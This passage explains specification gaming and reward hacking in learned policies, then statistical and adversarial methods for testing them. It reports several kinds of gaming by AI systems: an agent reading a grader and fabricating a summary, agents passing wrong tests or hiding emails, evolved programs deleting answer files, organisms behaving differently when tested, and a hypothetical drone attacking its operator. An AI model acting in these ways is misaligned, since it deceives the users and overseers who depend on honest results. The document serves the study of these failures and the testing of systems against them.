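Suppose people who rate recorded drives tend to favour smooth-looking paths, even when smoothness makes no difference to quality, and the learned reward gives quality a weight of α = 0.8 and smoothness a weight of 0.2. A path with quality 0.9 and smoothness 0.1 then earns a reward of 0.74. One with quality 0.7 and smoothness 1 earns 0.76, so training favours the worse path. The paper gives an example in which optimising a learned reward makes acceptable results rarer, although the reward had looked predictive in training.

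*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes giving less weight to the learned reward where it is likely to be wrong. That should help with unfamiliar behaviour, but if all the raters share a bias, the learned reward can be wrong even where its estimated uncertainty is low. Another approach keeps the hand-written reward and corrects it with human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that optimising the corrected reward produces a policy no worse than a reference policy.

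Developers can also look for loopholes before training begins. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner on a score that compares its path with up to three paths rated by people. They noticed that the score checks the path only at three and five seconds, so the car could go anywhere in between, and that it counts only the best match, so the planner could learn to copy whichever rated path was easiest. They added checks at one, two and four seconds and replaced the best match with a weighted average.

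On scenes held out from training, the planner's best result rose from 7.990 with the original score to 8.211 with both changes. Adding only the extra checks gave 7.965, no improvement. But the held-out test still used the original score, which evaluates the path only at three and five seconds, so it did not measure whether the path in between had become safer.

Closing these loopholes did not make the reward safe to optimise indefinitely. In one variant, where all the practice runs for a scene followed a single predicted type of manoeuvre, the policy's score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.156, while its score on held-out scenes fell from a peak of 7.864. Lu and colleagues call this a standard sign of reward hacking. It could equally be overfitting to the 338 driving sequences used for training, because the same kind of score fell on scenes the policy had not practised.

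## Recorded cases of policies gaming their objectives

Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty rewards on purpose, so they knew what to look for. In most recorded cases of specification gaming, though, the fault surprised the people who built the system. Readers usually learn of these cases from lists and retellings, which omit details and sometimes change them. Some of the best-known cases look weaker in the original papers.

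### A braking program that overflowed its simulator

In the late 1990s, Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used an evolutionary algorithm to write software that brakes landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the brake pressure for each 10 metres of cable that runs out. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of programs, keeps the best, and recombines and randomly alters them to make the next generation.

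*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) defines a program's score as the sum of its penalties over 25 simulated landings, with zero as a perfect score. A program incurs penalties if the aircraft needs more than 335 metres to stop, if the force on the cable exceeds 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot slows at more than 2.8 g, or if the force exceeds what the aircraft's structure can bear.

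*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers, describes how Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop programs for braking aircraft as they land. He expected the search to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. The programs were braking so violently that the force exceeded the largest number the simulator could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no force on the aircraft, and the landing earned no penalty.

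Feldt's 1998 article does not mention any of this. The 80 programs it covers failed on average in 13% of 10,000 test landings, and the best failed in 3.9%, so they cannot be the suspiciously perfect programs. None of the 400 programs in Feldt's *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999) exceeded the limit on cable force. The retelling also changes the setting from a runway to an aircraft carrier. Its explanation seems to lack a step, because in standard floating-point arithmetic a number too large to represent becomes infinity, not zero. An exploit of this kind probably occurred, but the exact mechanism is uncertain. The 1998 article does warn that the environment that scores the programs is a single point of failure.

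### Robots that gained energy from simulation errors

The same collection describes soft robots, made of simulated cells, that Cheney and colleagues evolved to move across the ground. To save computation, their simulator took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out with a corrective force. The robots vibrated and drifted swiftly using the energy this force added.

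Suppose a cell is moving downwards at 1 metre per second. With a step of 1 millisecond it can sink 1 millimetre before the simulator reacts, and with a step of 20 milliseconds it can sink 20 millimetres. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step gives the robot up to 400 times as much energy.

The researchers stopped the exploit by adding damping at the ground, setting a minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time step. The evidence is fairly good, because the account describes a specific fault and matching repairs, and the collection includes frames of the motion. Others have found similar faults. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers twitched small body parts to exploit errors in numerical integration, and Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid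 along the ground.

On real hardware, a policy of this kind would fail to move, and its developers would notice immediately. An error in tyre grip is more dangerous because the car can appear to drive normally until it has to stop.

### Head-on attacks in simulated dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning in billions of simulated fights.

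Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the scoring rule. An aircraft damages its opponent whenever the opponent is inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

Damage therefore accumulates five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500. The direction of attack makes no difference, so a head-on pass scores as well as an attack from behind.

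Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight and scored hits as the two aircraft approached each other. It sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Training rules require human pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart. A pilot who destroys an enemy at close range also risks flying into the debris.

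Pope and colleagues, whose program came second, produced the same behaviour by changing a reward. They rewarded one policy for getting behind its opponent. For two others, they replaced that term with a reward that depended only on pointing at the opponent, and those policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

Viewers of the public broadcast could see the tactic. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", as The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reports. The organisers' own account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), calls accurate forward gun attacks key to Heron's success, and lists the programs' perfect information about both aircraft among the contest's unrealistic features. Real sensors have errors far larger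 than one part in a million, yet Pope and colleagues found that differences of about that size between types of graphics processor could turn a win into a loss in this simulator, until they cut the policies' inputs and outputs to fewer decimal places.

The behaviour is very well documented, but it is a doubtful example of specification gaming. Aviation Week's *DARPA* notes that the training limits would not apply in real combat, and quotes Banger as saying that he would love an autonomous aircraft to take such a shot. The owner of an uncrewed aircraft may reasonably accept a risk of collision that a pilot would not. The contest did not show whether the tactic would work with noisy sensors, real bullets and debris.

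### A treatment policy for sepsis and its estimated benefit

Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a policy called the AI Clinician to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It learned from the records of 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The software divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each block. The reward depended on whether the patient survived.

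The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians had given. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the main result was that survival was best among patients whose actual doses were closest to those the policy recommended.

Survival is a sensible objective. The dispute concerns how to estimate it for a policy that has never treated anyone. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. In its basic form, a patient's weight is a product over all the blocks of the stay:

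weight = product of (new policy's probability of the recorded dose ÷ clinicians' probability of that dose)

If the new policy picks a single dose in each block, one mismatch with the clinicians' dose reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose the doses match in half of all blocks, independently. A two-day stay has 12 blocks, so all of them would match for one patient in 4,096. The estimate would then be based on about four of the 17,083 patients.

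*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four refinements of the method on sepsis treatment and judged all of them unreliable. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains that the weighting can even favour a harmful policy. A policy that never treats critically ill patients would look excellent. Clinicians almost always treat these patients, so their records, which contain most of the deaths, would get almost no weight.

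Training can exploit noise in the same records. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique of this problem. The usual treatments for very sick patients have consistently poor results, while rare treatments have few recorded results, some of which look good by chance. Suppose clinicians tried each of 25 unusual doses on five different patients, and 60% of such patients survive whatever the dose. The chance that at least one dose has a record of five survivors out of five is then 87%. If training takes the recorded survival rates at face value, the policy will favor that dose.

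Komorowski and colleagues replied to another critique, by Jeter and colleagues, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They found no indication that their policy favoured the least sick patients, but accepted that this kind of evaluation is very difficult and that their estimate might be biased. The critics showed that a bad policy could score well on such a measure, which is a serious reason to doubt the estimated benefit but does not prove that this policy was bad.

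### Interfering with the check

Some policies score well by changing what the grader sees. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object, with a reward based on human judgements. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the hand was holding the object.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes several exploits found by GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. In one experiment, the objective rewarded candidates for producing output close to the correct answers, which were stored in text files. Many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, but when the researchers read the programs, they found them still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, which caused the test to give full marks to every candidate. In another experiment, GenProg's repair of a sorting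 program made it always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his software measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

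Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same source as the normal ones. This helped, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test, and can still speed up later. Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking copying speeds in the main population. His explanation is supported by the result of his first repair, since removing the recognisable inputs reduced the effect. Selection for passing the test produced this behaviour without the organisms understanding that they were being tested.

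### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that a human operator sometimes forbade an attack, and that the drone killed the operator to keep scoring. When it lost points for that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, which was only a thought experiment.

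News outlets around the world reported this as a test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. There was no trained policy, reward function or simulator, so the story is not evidence of how any policy behaves.

The hypothetical describes a possible fault in a reward. A real policy could learn to attack the operator and the tower only if its simulator allowed those attacks and stopped the vetoes once the targets were gone. The policy would also have to try the attacks often enough during training to learn that they increased its reward.

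### Language-model agents

Language models now work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages, so they can game a task in ways that affect other people. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often they do. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well through an action its developers or users would not want. Two of the settings use the same programming task at different levels of difficulty.

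| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving angry customers the link for rating the service less often than friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a different email assistant |
| Sales | Meeting a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Programming (easy and hard) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
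| Multiple choice, wrong answer | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, bad action | Choosing a misaligned action because it brings a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed its objective at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file that should have contained the article it had to summarise was empty. It read the grading script, saw that it checked only the format of the answer, and made up a summary.

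To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first one further. The second model's rate of gaming was between 32% and 170% higher than the first's. The average increase was 301% in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and 43% in the other five. All four of the second models had trained on mathematics and programming problems with automatically checked answers.

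This is good evidence that such training increases gaming, but the reason is unclear. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them, so part of the increase reflects greater ability. In the pair behind the 32% figure, the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, and the later one had also received a second kind of training. The models may have learned specific exploits during training, or a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. One case provides direct evidence for the first explanation. Anthropic attributed Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that handled only the test cases partly to training that had rewarded such code.

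All six models in this comparison also gamed more often on a high reasoning setting than on a low one, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. However, the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all.

Instructions reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. When the prompt told models to skip any data-entry task they could not complete, gaming in that setting fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The equivalent instruction worked less well for programming. Explicitly forbidding the exploit brought gaming in the sales setting close to zero, but developers can only forbid exploits they have already thought of.

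Some of the measurements are open to question. A model that picks the answer the prompt says will score well may be following what looks like an instruction, and the researchers acknowledge that some settings may be ambiguous. In the customer-service and email settings, the measure is the difference between two rates, with negative values counted as zero, so chance pushes it up. If a model leaves out the rating link in 20% of conversations with each kind of customer, and the researchers run 100 of each, the measure will average about 2% even though the model treats both kinds alike. This bias is too small to explain the main results, but it matters when a reported rate is low.

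The leading models in the study date from 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. The tasks were short, and none involved long programming projects or operating a computer through its screen. The exact rates may therefore be poor estimates for current agents, which do much longer tasks. The comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning is more likely to remain relevant, since developers still train models this way.

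### What the cases have in common, and what lists leave out

In most of these cases, the stated goal was reasonable and the fault was in what was used to score behaviour: a simulator, a set of test files, a camera view or a statistical estimate. Adding another goal to the reward would not have fixed it. Fixing one fault can also expose another. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm placed all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists corrected their model, the algorithm found a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

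Researchers usually noticed these exploits because a score was too good or the behaviour looked absurd. A policy that gains a few percent from a small simulator error and otherwise behaves normally would probably go unnoticed, so published cases likely overrepresent exploits that are easy to see.

The lists of cases are also selective. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list begun in 2018, collected behaviours that were clearly hacks from earlier lists and accepted submissions from readers. By 2020 it had about 60 entries. Nobody recorded how many projects these came from, so the share of projects with a known case could be one in ten if there were 600 projects, or one in 10,000 if there were 600,000. The lists therefore show that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system, but not how often.

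Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report rates of gaming, but only for tasks they built to contain a loophole. An agent that exploits 20% of the loopholes it meets would game 0.2% of its tasks if one in 100 contained a loophole, and 10% if half did. To estimate the rate in actual use, a developer would also have to know what share of the agent's real tasks can be gamed.

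## What random testing can show, and how to search for rare failures

The simplest way to estimate how often a policy fails is to run it many times in ordinary conditions and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but measuring the rate of something as rare as a fatal crash takes an impractical number of runs. Testers therefore also search directly for situations in which the policy fails, a method called *falsification*. It can find failures that random testing would miss, but it usually doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

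### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a policy's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 per run, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A policy with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time, so the 95% describes the test and not the policy.

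Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table applies the same formula to more common events and to aviation, where the usual target for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

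| Event | Rate to beat | Testing needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash, US drivers | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported injury, US drivers | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Death, US drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic failure, airliner system | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They also found that excessive testing is still needed with models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix a program.

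These figures are minimums because they assume no deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. That chance rises to 22% for a fleet with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of the human rate. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

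Simulated runs are much cheaper, but the same formula applies. The simulated humanoid described earlier fell about once in 110,000 runs. To show that it falls less often than that, a tester would need 330,000 runs without a fall, more than the 300,000 runs it trained on.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A driving policy that acts twenty times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, but an hour on an empty motorway is closer to one test than to 72,000 independent ones. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial, but accept that independence is at best an approximation.

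They also found that the records need to separate the two ways a safety monitor can fail, which are intervening needlessly and missing a danger. If the records list only four failures in 50,000 decisions, an assessor cannot tell how many of the four were missed dangers. Even assessors who try to allow for this cautiously can claim more reliability than the evidence supports.

### New software and new cities

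A failure-free record applies only to the policy and conditions that produced it. Suppose a car fails once in 1,000 scenarios in the rain and once in a million in dry weather. It fails in about one in 91,000 scenarios in a city where 1% of them are rainy, but in about one in 5,000 where 20% are. That is 18 times as often, although the car and the possible types of weather are the same. For this reason, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes an operating domain by both which scenarios can occur and how often each one does.

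A software update changes the policy, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly the same test score can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A retrained driving policy may therefore fail where the old one did not. Strictly, testing has to start over after each update, and developers would replace a policy many times during a test lasting 12.5 years.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider trends across successive versions of a system useful for planning tests but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Even if human drivers have had to take over from each version of a car less often than from the last, the next version may be less safe, because one bad update can break the trend.

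### What earlier evidence can add

Road testing is rarely the only evidence of a car's safety. For example, a car may have a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop, and engineers can check it by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues combine this kind of evidence with road miles using Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of confidence and updates it as results come in.

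Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. The assessor makes no claim about what the car is like if that is false, so the method assumes the worst. For a record without deaths, the worst case is a car only just less safe than a human driver, because such a car is unacceptable but is the hardest to expose by testing. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is approximately:

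θ / (θ + (1 − θ) · e^(−pn))

Here p is the human death rate per mile. If the prior confidence θ is 0.9, confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is 0.1, it takes 476 million miles. The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior confidence, so if the 90% is a guess, the resulting 95% is too. The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the one it started from, however many miles the car drives.

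The same approach can carry evidence over to a new city or a new version. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city. If the assessor is certain that it will be at least as safe in the second, it needs no more testing there. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million required in the first city because the assessor there was 90% confident that the car met its design goal, while the calculation for the second city uses only the weaker belief that the car is probably at least as safe as before.

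Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a car tested in winter will operate in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then provide about as much evidence as 120 such summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. The example covers only a change in conditions, and the researchers leave software changes for future work.

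### Sampling dangerous situations more often

If a policy fails once in a million runs, estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, since the random variation in a count of 100 is about 10. Plain random sampling would take about 100 million runs to produce that many failures.

*Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. It then corrects for the change by giving each run x a weight:

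w(x) = probability of x in ordinary use / probability of x under the proposal

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose an ideal proposal makes failures 100,000 times as common, so that 10% of runs fail, and each failed run has a weight of 0.00001. If about 90 of 900 runs fail, the estimate is about 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 900)), or 10%, which would take 100 million runs to reach without the proposal.

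A bad proposal can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose half of a car's failures happen when another vehicle cuts in and half involve pedestrians at night, but the tester knows only about the first kind. Under the tester's proposal, 10% of runs end in a cut-in failure, and one in a billion ends in a pedestrian failure. After 900 runs, the tester will almost certainly have seen no pedestrian failures and will report a failure probability of one in two million, with an apparent error of about 10%. The true probability is twice as high. If a pedestrian failure did occur, it would have a weight of 500 and raise the estimate to more than 0.5. Almost every use of the method would therefore give a wrong answer, even though the average over endless repetitions would be correct.

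The usual protection is to draw some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. If half of them come from there, no weight can exceed 2. This prevents wild estimates, but the tester will still probably miss the pedestrian failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence even if the proposal is poor. One term in it is:

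7 · ln(2/β) · W / (3(N − 1))

N is the number of runs, W is the largest possible weight, and 1 − β is the confidence. With 900 runs, 95% confidence and a largest weight of 2, this term alone is about 0.019, so the test cannot show that the failure probability is below about 2%. Reducing the term to one in a million takes about 17 million runs. The 900 runs in the ideal case are enough only if the tester already knows that the proposal covers every kind of failure.

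Importance sampling can still save many runs when failures are less rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a car that has to brake behind another. A simplified model that assumed braking at 8 m/s² had classed a set of starting speeds and gaps as safe, but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². Their software first learned roughly which starting points led to a collision, then sampled that region more heavily. With N samples, the difference between the upper limit on the failure probability and its true value shrank nearly in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for plain sampling.

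### Learning from near misses and weaker policies

Importance sampling needs a good proposal, and a tester who has never seen a failure has little to base one on. *Subset simulation* approaches the failure in stages, using near misses as a guide:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and rank them by how close the car came to a collision.
2. Keep the closest 10%. Make small random changes to them until there are 1,000 scenarios that come at least as close, in the proportions in which they would occur in ordinary use.
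3. Repeat until about 10% of the scenarios end in a collision.

Each stage multiplies the probability by 0.1, so a failure with a probability of one in a million takes six stages and about 6,000 runs. If the runs within a stage were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. The actual error is larger, because many runs are slightly altered copies of the same few scenarios.

The method works only if selecting near misses brings the search closer to the failure. If a car keeps a comfortable gap until it misreads a sign and turns into oncoming traffic, selecting the scenarios with the smallest gaps will direct the search away from that failure.

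Policies fail often early in training. Uesato and colleagues, who trained the humanoid, used these early failures to train a network that predicts how likely a failure is from given starting conditions. They then ran the final policy mainly from starts with a high predicted risk, and weighted the results to correct the estimated failure rate for this selection. On the humanoid and in a driving simulator, this found failures and estimated their rate in minutes to hours instead of days. It needed little extra data, since training had already produced much of it. The method relies on the final policy failing in similar situations to its earlier, weaker versions, so it will be slow to find a failure that appeared only late in training.

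### A tester that learns

The methods above mostly choose how a run begins. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) also decides what happens during the run, by making the tester itself a reinforcement learner. The policy under test stays fixed. At each step, the tester chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of another vehicle, and it learns from a reward designed to produce likely failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use this version of the algorithm:

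1. The tester adds a disturbance a to what the policy observes and receives log p(a), where p(a) is how likely that disturbance is in ordinary use. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost more.
2. The policy acts on the false observation and the simulator moves everything forward one step.
3. If the run ends without a collision, the tester receives a large penalty, plus a further penalty proportional to the smallest distance between the vehicles. A collision brings no penalty.
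4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the tester, and the next run begins.

The logarithms of the probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among the sequences that cause a collision, the most likely one earns the highest reward. If the position errors follow a bell curve, an error of k standard deviations lowers the reward by k²/2 compared with no error. Suppose the tester can cause a crash with either one error of 4 standard deviations, for a penalty of 8, or ten errors of 1 standard deviation, for a total penalty of 5. It earns more with the ten small errors, because that sequence is about 20 times as likely. Rewarding likelihood is the main difference between this tester and the adversaries that beat KataGo, which trained only to win.

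The additional penalty shrinks as the vehicles come closer together, so the tester has something to learn from before it has caused any collisions. If the penalty for a run without a collision is too small, the tester does best by adding almost no disturbance and accepting that penalty.

While reinforcement learning tends to settle on one successful strategy, *diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) is designed to produce many different failures. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates examples by gradually refining random noise. The model first learns from ordinary sequences of disturbances. The tester then runs new sequences from the model, keeps those that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them, and repeats these steps with a stricter threshold. This resembles subset simulation, except that the diffusion model produces the new sequences.

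### Finding collisions in a commercial truck's software

Until recently, researchers had tried AST and DiFS mainly on simple driving models. Warner and colleagues, at Stanford University and Torc Robotics, applied both to Torc's commercial software for automated trucks, running in a commercial simulator. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a motorway. The testing software did not need access to the planner's internal workings. It added errors only to the other vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. Errors along the road had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 centimetres for each metre of distance, and errors across the road were smaller.

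The researchers chose these errors to represent the worst performance that a safety requirement might allow, rather than measuring them on real sensors. A truck whose sensors meet the requirement should therefore do at least as well.

The first 2,000 scenarios, run with random errors, took about 26 hours and produced no collisions. A simple car-following model crashed in 40.1% of its random tests. AST and DiFS were then given 1,000 training runs each and evaluated on 300 more.

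| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

By the formula for failure-free testing, 2,000 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate with random sensor errors is below about 0.15%. A truck whose sensors are as poor as the requirement allows could still crash in one out of 1,000 cut-ins.

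AST chose the errors in order to cause collisions, so the 94.6% is not the truck's collision rate. The fourth column suggests that AST often chose errors so unlikely that sensors meeting the requirement would almost never produce them. DiFS's failures were about as likely as ordinary random errors. DiFS therefore found far fewer collisions, but those are probably more relevant to real driving.

DiFS caused nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. Four of the collisions could have been avoided only by braking harder than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck can manage. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, since the truck could have braked hard enough to avoid them.

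To see what the AST failures had in common, Warner and colleagues analysed 300 of them with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of examples varies. The failures fell into three groups. Errors along the road affected the outcome more than errors across it, and errors just before the collision mattered most. They then built a typical sequence of errors for each group, and these sequences caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. The trained AST tester also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the cut-in distance was 5 metres longer or shorter.

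This is good evidence that directed search works on software well beyond the usual academic examples. But it covers only one planner and a narrow range of manoeuvres, and the researchers did not check whether any of the failures would occur on a real truck.

### Fuzzing policies

Software engineers have long tested programs by *fuzzing*, or running them on many randomly altered inputs. A fuzzer for policies keeps a pool of starting situations. It picks one, alters it slightly, runs the policy and adds the new situation to the pool if the result looks promising. MDPFuzz, a 2022 fuzzer, favours situations in which a small change has a large effect and those that lead the policy into sequences of states that earlier tests had not covered.

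Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, present an open-source tool for running fuzzing and other tests on policies trained by reinforcement learning. It works by intercepting the two functions that most such simulators share, one that starts a run and one that advances it by a step. The researchers used it to compare three ways of finding failures in a publicly available policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each method varied the force that pushed the craft at the start:

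- Random testing drew the forces at random, and revealed that the policy was especially unsafe when something pushed the craft downwards and to the right.
- An evolutionary search kept the forces that led to the lowest rewards and varied them, and it found specific clusters of failures.
- A version of MDPFuzz, without its preference for new states, also found clusters.

The three methods found different failures even though the tests varied only two numbers, far fewer than can vary in a driving scenario. A tester who used only one method would have missed some of this policy's failures.

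The tool can also test a policy when nobody can say exactly what the policy should do. In a *metamorphic test*, the tester changes a situation in a way that should have a predictable effect on the result. Gross and colleagues tested a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart by comparing pairs of starting states, one easier than the other because the pole was closer to upright. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy succeeded from the harder start and failed from the easier one.

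Running the tests often takes most of the computing time, so it helps to skip those unlikely to reveal a failure. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present a way to do this for teams of agents trained on a shared reward. Each agent has a network that predicts the team's future reward. If one agent predicts 100 from the starting position and another predicts 20, at least one of them is wrong, and the team may coordinate badly. Their method runs only the tests in which the predictions differ by more than a set amount. In most of the configurations they tried, it found more failures than random or genetic search without this filter. It compares predictions only at the starting position, so it misses disagreements that arise later.

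### What counts as a failure

A search detects only behaviour that meets its failure criterion. Like a reward function, that criterion is a written objective and can differ from the intended one. In Pan and colleagues' study, cars stopped on the slip road to keep the motorway moving, which a search for collisions would not have detected.

Some failure criteria use the policy's reward. In their study of teams, Gross, Betten and Spieker count a run as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold taken from the policy's ordinary runs, such as two standard deviations below the average or a low percentile. If the threshold is the fifth percentile, about 5% of ordinary runs count as failures however safe the policy is. Such a threshold is reasonable for comparing search methods, but it does not show whether any run was dangerous. The researchers had little choice, because two of their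 four environments define no failure, and in the other two every recorded run met the built-in failure condition.

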